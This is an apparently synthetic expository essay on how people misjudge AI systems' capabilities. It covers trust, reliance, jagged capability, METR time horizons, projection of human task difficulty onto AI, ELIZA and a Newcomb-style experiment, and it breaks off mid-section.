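# Attributing Near-Omniscience to AI Systems and Learning Their Limits

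## Trust, reliance and capability, and how they are measured

People who use AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude often misjudge what those systems can do. Some treat an assistant as nearly all-knowing and expect a sound answer to every question they ask about code, law, medicine or travel. Others dismiss it after one silly mistake. Psychologists and computer scientists study both errors, and they disagree about the causes and about which error does more harm. Some argue that people judge a machine much as they would judge another person. Others think that people defer to it before they have seen it do anything, or that rejecting good advice is the bigger problem. Comparing these claims requires separate terms for several things that people usually call "trust".

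In an ordinary case, a man who runs a small web shop asks an assistant about a bug in his checkout code that two freelancers have failed to find. The assistant finds it in a minute. That evening he asks it whether he can deduct the cost of his home office, gets a clear answer, and relies on it to file his tax return without looking anything up.

His belief that a system this good at code will also be good at tax is a *capability attribution*, a belief about which tasks a system will do well and how reliably. His *trust* is his expectation that the system will perform as he needs it to, which nobody else can observe. Filing the return is *reliance*, or acting on the system's output, and an observer could record it. These three usually go together, but they don't have to. He might think well of the assistant's tax knowledge and still pay an accountant because a fine would ruin him, or doubt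 the answer and file anyway because the deadline is midnight. The case also doesn't show that he made a mistake, because if the assistant is good on home-office deductions, he has saved himself a fee.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people carry their beliefs about an AI's ability from one task to an unrelated one, such as from code to tax. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults three unrelated tasks with the same simulated assistant. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures, and the order of the tasks varied. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to get the next item right on a scale from 0 to 100. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated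 with a belief about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or about 4 points in a simpler version of the analysis.

Biswas and colleagues treat zero carry-over as the rational standard, which is strict. Someone who knows that one system sits behind all the jobs has some reason to expect its results to be related, even though in this experiment they weren't. So people do carry beliefs across tasks, but how far they ought to depends on the system. (Researchers call the rule by which a person goes from one answer to a forecast about other questions the human generalization function.)

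### Appropriate reliance

The idea that there is a right amount of trust is older than chatbots. Its best-known version comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, written when "automation" mostly meant systems such as autopilots and plant controls. Lee and See wanted people to use a machine where it does well and stop where it does badly, not simply to trust it more. They called this appropriate reliance, and they held that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

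In this tradition, *calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task. (Model calibration refers instead to how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.) Lee and See also asked how finely a person's trust distinguishes a machine's better functions from its worse ones. Making these distinctions is much harder with a program that will attempt nearly any request than with an autopilot.

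For a single answer, the possibilities fit in a small table.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance, if the user could have done better without it | Appropriate rejection |

Because of the condition on *overreliance*, a traveller who follows a poor translation of a sign she cannot read has not over-relied if her only alternative was to guess. The table leaves out a second form of *underreliance*, in which a person never opens a system that would have helped, so there is no output to accept or reject.

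The table also shows why an acceptance rate that matches the system's accuracy is not enough. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. One user accepts all 100, including the 20 wrong ones. A second user has heard that the assistant is right 80% of the time, so she accepts 80 answers but picks them at random. On average, she accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones, for a total of 32 misjudgments. Her overall level of trust matches the assistant's accuracy, but she misjudges more answers than the first user because she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

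Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire (e.g. "How far do you agree that you can rely on this system?") and reliance by counting the answers people accept. These measures can disagree, partly because people differ in self-confidence. Biswas and colleagues found that, among participants who held the same belief about the assistant's accuracy, those more confident in their own ability handed over fewer questions. Two people can therefore give the same questionnaire response and behave differently. Stakes and effort can also make the measures disagree. Finally, questionnaires normally cover the system as a whole, while counts of accepted answers reflect decisions about particular answers.

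Counting how often users accept an assistant's answers can overstate reliance, because a user who had already reached the same answer is also counted as accepting it. Biswas and colleagues avoided this by asking participants, before they saw any answer, whether they wanted to respond themselves or let the assistant do it. But this measures willingness to delegate a question without seeing the answer, and most people who use an assistant read the answer first. High trust scores do not establish overreliance, and neither does a high acceptance rate unless the researcher also reports which of the accepted answers were wrong.

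### Jagged capability

*Jagged capability* means succeeding at some tasks people find hard while failing at some they find easy. This pattern in AI systems makes trust harder to calibrate, because people expect abilities to go together as they do in humans. A person who can repair a difficult program can nearly always follow a simple formatting instruction, but an AI system that can do the first may fail at the second.

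In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished research papers to AI agents, programs that work through a task on a computer by themselves. The agents were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics processors. With almost no help, they surveyed the literature, debugged crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would grade conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

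The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. They started from sensible hypotheses, close to the ones the human authors had first tried, and dropped them after small, weak tests. None of the fifteen rounds of automated self-review produced an acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed their approach. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, over a nine-page limit. The agents missed a limit that a first-year student could have kept to, even though they got experiments to run that few first-year students could have.

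This evidence comes from two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and could compare it with their own approach to the question. However, the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain them. Stronger models have come out since, but METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported a similar split in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR found continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff thought that none of the evaluations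 the models designed were useful. A likely reason for the split is that developers can train a model by trial and reward most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics.

Success rates also vary widely inside a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves a finished model. These are the company's estimates about its own work. They show unevenness more than jaggedness in the strict sense, since people may well find the last kind of task harder too. Still, a user who has just watched an agent monitor a training run successfully can't assume it will do as well at the other tasks.

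### Capability and reliability

Jaggedness refers to differences between tasks, but a system's results can also vary on a single task. It can solve a problem on Monday and fail on the same request on Tuesday. A single demonstration is therefore mostly evidence of capability, which is what a system can do, rather than reliability, which is how dependably it does it.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each AI agent attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It describes how difficult the tasks are,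 not how long the agent can work alone.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, in which only 31 of 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). At 80% success the horizon falls to about 3 hours; Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the figure second-hand as 3 hours and 6 minutes.

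By a rough calculation, an AI system that succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks would still fail about one in ten one-hour tasks, so someone who hears "16 hours" may overestimate how safe a one-hour task is. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so two points determine it. A curve through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours gives roughly 90% at one hour. The 16-hour figure is only a lower bound, but a higher value barely changes the result.

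A user also needs to know how a system's failures are distributed across tasks. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the time horizon of OpenAI's older GPT-5, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this called outcome consistency. Each task is run several times and given a score of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average score over all the tasks.

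A task that the agent always completes or always fails contributes 1 to the score, and a task it completes half the time contributes 0. Two agents with the same 50% success rate can therefore score differently. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks on every run scores 1, and its user can learn which tasks to give it. An agent that solves each task on half of its runs scores 0, and its user can learn only its average success rate. METR's description of GPT-5 corresponds to a score of about two-thirds, if the third of tasks with mixed results are assumed to succeed half the time.

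Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests general assistance such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They ran every task five times. Accuracy improved much faster than overall reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task. Several models also did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

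Newer models did improve on other parts of reliability. They broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. The study's evidence is limited, with one software set-up per benchmark and only 26 usable tasks in τ-bench. The researchers also consider the objection that a system that is always right is automatically consistent, so progress in capability should eventually fix inconsistency. They accept this for a perfect system but reply that current models are far from perfect. The reply holds for the tasks they tested, but it is weaker for narrow jobs on which a model already almost never fails.

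### What has changed since 2023

METR measured a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. A user who believed that GPT-4 could do anything would soon have seen it fail. High expectations are now right far more often, and the share of tasks on which they are right is still rising. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

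As a system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors become harder to learn from. Ten checks of a system that is right 60% of the time turn up about four mistakes, enough to start seeing where they cluster, while twenty checks of a system that is right 95% of the time turn up about one. Because most checks of the more accurate system confirm that it was right, a sensible person checks it less.

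Published measurements are only partly helpful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons like METR's badly overstate what AI manages on real research inside OpenAI and Google. METR partly agrees, acknowledging that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents score considerably lower when people judge their output as a whole. Users' own sense of difficulty can also mislead them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes a person carries almost no information about how hard it is for an AI. Human time is a decent guide outside that range, but many everyday requests probably take about that long.

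Specialists also misjudge what AI systems can and cannot do. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to predict how the agents would do. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help.

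## The view that people judge AI by a model of human ability

The man who filed his tax return on an assistant's word had some reason to trust it, because a person who can find a bug that two freelancers missed rarely gets simple things wrong. Several economists and computer scientists think the error lies in this inference. In their view, people observe what an AI system does accurately enough, but generalise from it using a rule that holds only for humans.

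The rule works well among people. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add fractions, and examiners rely on regularities like this when they estimate a pupil's ability from a few dozen questions. Suppose a manager hires a worker who is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong worker succeeds at 95% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones, and a weak worker at 70% and 10%. After seeing the result of a single job, the manager can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the worker is strong.

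| What the manager sees | Chance if the worker is strong | Chance if the worker is weak | Belief that the worker is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard job | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Success on an easy job | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Failure on a hard job | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Failure on an easy job | 5% | 30% | 14% |

Success on a hard job and failure on an easy one each move her belief by 36 points, while success on an easy job moves it by only 8. This reasoning works because weak workers fail at hard jobs far more often than strong ones do. If a machine fails equally often on easy and hard jobs, the difficulty of a job should not affect how impressive a success is or how damning a failure is.

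### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) formalized this idea in *Human Learning about AI*. In their theory, an observer assumes that whoever does the tasks has a single level of ability, $\theta$, and that each task has a difficulty, $\delta$. The chance of success, $p(\theta, \delta)$, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer also assumes the pattern in the table, in which success on a hard task is the best evidence of high ability and failure on an easy task is the best evidence of low ability. Dreyfuss and Raux call this set of assumptions the Ability Model. It could also apply to a machine if the observer knew which tasks were hard for the machine.

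She usually doesn't, so she falls back on what people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that she perceives for the AI as

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

where $\delta^{H}$ is the task's difficulty for people, $\delta^{A}$ is its difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At $\lambda = 0$ she ranks tasks correctly for the machine, and at $\lambda = 1$ she ranks them exactly as she would for a person. If $\lambda$ is above zero, she should expect less of the AI on tasks that people find hard, even before she has seen it do anything. After she sees one result, her belief should rise most if it was a success on a human-hard task and fall most if it was a failure on a human-easy one.

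To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict how well the AI would do. They gave adults online 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, and it failed on about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

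In the main experiment, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. All of them first tried each problem themselves, and they earned money for accurate estimates. The first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. When 10% more people had failed a problem, the estimate for ChatGPT was about 3 points lower, and the estimate for a person was nearly 7 points lower. ChatGPT's real success rate was about the same on easy and hard problems, so participants overrated it on the easy ones and underrated it on the hard ones.

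The averages do not show this. Participants' mean estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right, so they would have looked well calibrated if asked only about its overall accuracy. Yet 43% of the individual estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a person. Only 3% of participants gave ChatGPT 100% on every problem, so complete confidence in it was usually limited to particular problems.

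Each participant then learned how ChatGPT, or the person, had done on one other problem and estimated again. In the success condition, the "hard" problems were about 80 points more difficult than the "easy" ones. By the fitted slope, a success on a hard problem raised belief in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Difficulty mattered less for failures. Over a difficulty gap of 68 points, a failure on an easy problem lowered belief by roughly 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may have seen a failure on an easy problem as less relevant because the problem they were forecasting was hard. The experiment supports the claim about impressive successes more firmly than the claim about silly mistakes.

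### From beliefs to delegation

A distorted belief about AI matters most when someone has to divide work between people and machines. Suppose an AI beats people at hard tasks but loses to them at easy ones, so that a firm does best by giving it only the hard tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can never settle on this arrangement. When the firm sees the AI beat people at hard tasks, it concludes that the AI has more ability and will do better at every task, so it hands over the easy tasks as well. Not using the AI at all is always stable, because the firm then never sees a result that would change its mind.

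They tested a milder version of this prediction by varying how human the AI seemed. Participants decided sixty times whether a person or an AI should attempt a mathematics problem, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. For one group, the AI was presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another group, it was presented as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI every kind of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

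A human-like presentation seems to encourage all-or-nothing use, even after sixty results. But the theorem assumes total projection. Under that assumption nobody should settle on mixed use, yet more than half of the Morgan group did. The sample was also small, at 117 people. In an earlier round with 309 people, the black-box presentation reduced full adoption but did not lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. The figures above come from that second round.

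The theory also predicts that people can trust AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. They showed 905 current and expectant parents real exchanges in which Dewey had answered the wrong question. Parents had rated the replies as equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, but advice on baby food is not.

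Belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% further after strange errors than after understandable ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or a set of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or about 6 and 15 people. Dreyfuss and Raux regard the harsher reaction to strange errors as a mistake because users find most of Dewey's answers highly useful. But a parent who had seen only failures could not know that, so some caution was reasonable. The experiment is stronger evidence that people judge a machine's errors by how human they are than that people judge them too harshly.

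### The human generalization function

Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people reason about ability and difficulty. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tried to learn the rule from data without assuming such a structure. They called this rule the human generalization function.

Each respondent first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a language model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test sets: MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains reasoning problems chosen to be difficult for language models. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgments.

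In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. Seeing a system correctly answer a question about a television comedy did not change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change beliefs and showed respondents more of those in later rounds.

BERT could then predict fairly well whether a new pair would change people's minds. It scored 0.81 on 492 pairs held back for testing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple rule based only on whether the system's answer was right scored 0.60. So people generalise in regular ways that depend on what the questions are about. BERT's predictions also resemble the Ability Model in places. It predicted a change of belief more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, answering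 a basic question about colour correctly barely improved a system's reputation in chemistry, but answering it wrongly harmed that reputation somewhat.

This matters for how anyone compares systems. A standard test gives every system the same questions. In ordinary use, people choose the questions according to what they think a system can do, so its performance in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

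where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of questions $x$ among those that people give to system $f$, and $t$ is 1 if the system's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better system can do worse by this measure if its successes attract questions that it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. A user soon learns the limits of the first system, sends it only arithmetic and gets no errors. She assumes the second system is good at all mathematics. If she sends it ten questions of each kind, it gets ten wrong and twenty right, compared with ten right answers from the arithmetic system. Whether she is worse off with the second system depends on how much harm an error does.

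The researchers then scored eight real systems, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. A system scored well if people expected it to be right where it was right and wrong where it was wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, ahead of GPT-3.5 with 0.528. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, to represent a user who acts only when 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. Alpaca, a far smaller system, came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

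That conclusion is stronger than the scores support. The researchers divide each score by the system's highest possible score, and with a weight of 99, nearly all of the result depends on the questions that the system got wrong. The result is close to people's average doubt about the system's answers to those questions, regardless of how many there were. People apparently gave GPT-4's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, and they gave Alpaca's almost the same. GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The gap between the two systems is also small for an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores do suggest that people were no better at spotting where the stronger system would fail.

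### Slow updating and carry-over

A single answer is weak evidence, and real users see many. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each participant saw thirty answers, for a total of 7,200, and learned the correct one every time. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

In the version of Bayes' rule that the researchers used, a belief has a weight as well as a level. The weight is the number of imagined past trials that the belief is worth. Someone who starts with belief $b_0$, worth $n_0$ imagined trials, and then sees $s$ successes in $n$ real ones should end at

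$$b = \frac{n_0 b_0 + s}{n_0 + n}$$

Suppose a user believes that an assistant is right 60% of the time, as confidently as if she had seen it get six out of ten answers right. She then watches it get nine out of ten right. Combined, that makes fifteen out of twenty, so under Bayes' rule her estimate rises to 75%. If she updates only half as much as the rule implies, her estimate rises to 67.5%.

When she gives the assistant an unrelated task, the measured carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10 turns her gain of 7.5 points into a gain of 2 or 3. Suppose her estimate of its accuracy therefore starts at 57.5% instead of 55%. If the assistant gets only three out of ten right on the new task, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to about 44%, but half-rate updating leaves it at about 51%. The assistant's real accuracy is 30%, so after ten corrections her estimate is still 21 points too high. Without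 the carry-over, it would have ended at about 49%. In this example, slow updating adds about 7 points to her error and the carry-over adds about 2.

To find each participant's weight $n_0$, the researchers asked what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The figure of one half therefore means that participants updated more slowly than their hypothetical answers implied. Many of those answers made no sense (some people said that a correct answer would lower their belief), and the strictest analysis could use fewer than half of the trials. Looser rules gave nearly the same rate, 0.47 to 0.49. But random error in this kind of benchmark tends to make people look less responsive than they are, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

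Carry-over is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most of their respondents did not generalise between unrelated questions, because the amount carried over is small. One correct answer would take the user in the example from 60% to 63.6% by Bayes' rule, or to about 62% if the user updated at half that rate. Less than one point of that gain would carry over to an unrelated task, and few people would change a stated estimate for so little. The shop owner's generalisation from code to tax is therefore unlikely to come from one good answer, but it could build up over weeks of good answers about code.

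Some of the measured carry-over may also reflect temperament, since an optimistic person will give high ratings at the end of one task and the start of the next without inferring anything from the first. When Biswas and colleagues allowed for stable differences between people in their main analysis, the estimate fell from about 4 points to 3. Experience must account for part of the rest, because the order of the tasks was random and the assistant's real accuracy on one task still predicted the starting belief on the next when the researchers left participants' earlier beliefs out of the analysis.

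Whether carrying a belief over is a mistake depends on how a system's abilities hang together. If accuracy on two kinds of task has the same average $m$ and the same spread, with a correlation of $r$ between them, the best simple forecast for the new task is

$$m + r\,(b - m)$$

where $b$ is the accuracy on the old task. A carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10 is then exactly right when the correlation is 0.3 to 0.4. The experiment punished any carry-over, because each participant met all three accuracy levels once, and a good result on one task therefore meant worse results on the others. Real systems don't follow such a schedule. With them, carry-over makes most sense for someone who has no idea how strong the system is, and much less for someone who already knows its general level.

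### Whether human difficulty still misleads

The argument depends on a mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI systems. Dreyfuss and Raux showed this mismatch for a 2023 system on one set of problems, and they say they did not intend their figures to describe the best models. The ranking by Vafa and colleagues stops at GPT-4. Later work has mostly examined the systems rather than the people who judge them, and its findings are mixed.

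Several studies found that a model's success on one task is poor evidence that it will succeed on another that people would consider closely related. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) compared pairs of harder and easier problems and found models that solved the harder one but failed the easier. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation. A test written for people can measure understanding because people misunderstand in familiar ways, which a few well-chosen questions will expose. A language model may misunderstand in other ways and still pass. For example, it might define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one. The researchers found high rates of such failures in literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, even among models with strong test results.

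A language model's performance can vary widely even within a single dataset, where users might most expect it to be consistent. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models predicted different facts about the people or things in a dataset, and found that a model's expertise in the subject did not explain the variation. Researchers can also expect too much consistency. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns social scientists who use language models in place of survey participants that a good match on one question can lead them to expect human-like results on related ones.

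Other evidence suggests that how difficult a task is for people weakly predicts how difficult it is for AI. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with about 10,000 human solvers on each of a series of *New York Times* spelling puzzles. To some extent, models missed the same words that people tended to miss. The rank correlation was about 0.3 for four open Qwen models, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku. It was no higher for a larger Qwen model than for a smaller one, so the alignment does not simply grow with size. METR's time horizons depend on a similar relationship between human and AI difficulty, but Fithian found it largely missing among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

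This weakens the criticism of ordinary users. On the problems that Dreyfuss and Raux chose, people should not have projected human difficulty onto the AI at all. But where human and machine difficulty are moderately correlated, a sensible forecaster would expect an AI to do somewhat worse on tasks that people find harder, perhaps by about as much as their participants expected. Projection does most harm when tasks are similarly difficult for humans, because a person's sense of what is easy is then a poor guide to which ones the AI will get right, and when the AI fails in ways that people do not.

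Language models can also misjudge what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), researchers asked language models how hard students would find exam questions. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, and the models' estimates tended to agree with one another rather than with the students' results. The researchers gave the models no examples of real students' errors, which might have helped. Still, if a user asks an assistant which of her questions are easy, its answer may not match what people find easy.

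### What projection leaves unexplained

The view is an awkward explanation of near-omniscience because it predicts underestimation as readily as overestimation. People who assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI should doubt an AI on the hardest questions. Participants in the mathematics experiment did, and ChatGPT did better on those questions than they expected. The theory also covers enthusiasm after an impressive success and rejection after a silly mistake, which other researchers call algorithm aversion. Dreyfuss and Raux count this breadth as a strength, because experiments have found both reactions. But someone who still expects an assistant to know everything after seeing it fail at something simple is not reasoning as the theory describes.

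People may also assume from the outset that AI is better than humans. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had participants answer questions alongside either another person or an AI agent and repeatedly rate their partner's performance. Participants expected the AI to do significantly better than a person and to vary less between types of problem, which is the opposite of jagged capability. The gentler slope that Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT fits this pattern.

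Dreyfuss and Raux answer this by comparing all participants' estimates for ChatGPT with the estimates for a random person made by the most optimistic tenth of participants. The slopes were nearly equal, at 0.32 and 0.35 points per point of difficulty. On this reading, people judge AI as they would a very able person who would find most of the problems easy. This preserves the theory, but only by taking people's high opinion of AI as given. The theory explains how people revise and extend a belief about ability, but explains much less about where the belief started.

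Not everyone seems to judge AI by a human model, either. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Some asked it questions as they would ask a person, because they thought it responded like one. Others broke their requests into short pieces or described everything in detail, because they had different ideas about how it produced its answers, and no approach dominated. Because the evidence comes from interviews with students, the study can show that several mental models exist but not how common each one is.

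Participants' reactions to failure are more of a problem for the theory. When Copilot did not return what they wanted, they frequently blamed themselves for writing a poor prompt. In the Ability Model, every failure is evidence about the system. But a user who blames herself for a failure does not count it against the system, so she can keep believing in the system however many mistakes it makes on easy tasks.

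People can also form a belief from what they have heard about a system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes overestimation as inferring too much from an AI's scale, as when a worker assumes that a bigger model must be that much better at her own task. Beliefs also vary with a person's general inclination to trust automation, which Biswas and colleagues measured on a five-point scale before their experiment. Each additional point was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher, roughly three times the carry-over in the worked example. Participants reported the first of these beliefs before the assistant had answered anything.

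## The view that people grant AI authority before seeing evidence

Some researchers think that what people believe about an assistant before it has answered anything matters more than what they later infer from its results. On their account, the shop owner would have trusted the assistant about tax even if he had never asked it about his checkout code, and the bug it found only confirmed what he already assumed.

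This view predicts that people will defer to an AI the first time they use it, and on questions where nobody could have seen it succeed. It also predicts that the AI's failures will do little to change their minds.

### What ELIZA's users supplied

The oldest evidence comes from ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the user typed, split the sentence around it and rearranged the pieces into a reply. Such a rule can turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it works the same way for any words after "I am" (Weizenbaum, 1966). When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

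ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1967) explained in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that he chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, which protected their impression that it understood them. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room.

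*How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* reprints a 1966 passage in which Weizenbaum warned that the illusion that a program understands might bring with it the illusion that it has "judgment deserving of credibility". Ten years later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people.

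ELIZA shows that people will attribute understanding to a program that has done nothing difficult, but it is much weaker evidence that they grant a program authority. Weizenbaum told users to pretend throughout that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the program's replies deteriorated quickly when they stopped. He had also looked for a setting in which the program's ignorance would not spoil the effect. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes his remark that nobody thinks less of a psychiatrist who asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco. Users therefore had little chance to catch the program in a factual error. The secretary's request shows that she considered the conversation private, but people can feel that way about something, such as a diary, without taking advice from it.

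### Giving up a sure dollar

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested the idea with real money by adapting Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about prediction and choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969.

A participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A contains one dollar. The experimenters tell her that an AI system has already predicted her choice. Box B contains three dollars if the system predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both.

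| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes only Box B** | 3 dollars | Nothing |
| **She takes both boxes** | 4 dollars | 1 dollar |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted, because nothing she does now can change what Box B contains. If she reasons this way, she takes both. But if she thinks the AI usually predicts people's choices correctly, she may notice that people who take only Box B tend to find three dollars in it, while people who take both tend to find it empty. She may then treat her own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted and take only Box B, giving up the certain dollar. Philosophers call the first approach causal reasoning and the second evidential reasoning.

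In the first of four studies, 100 people faced an "AI system", drawn as a robot whose eyes followed the mouse cursor, and 100 faced a random picker wheel with the same payoffs. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group. In the second study, with 601 people, 45% gave up the dollar when they saw only the label "AI system", 42% did with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 15% did with a random generator.

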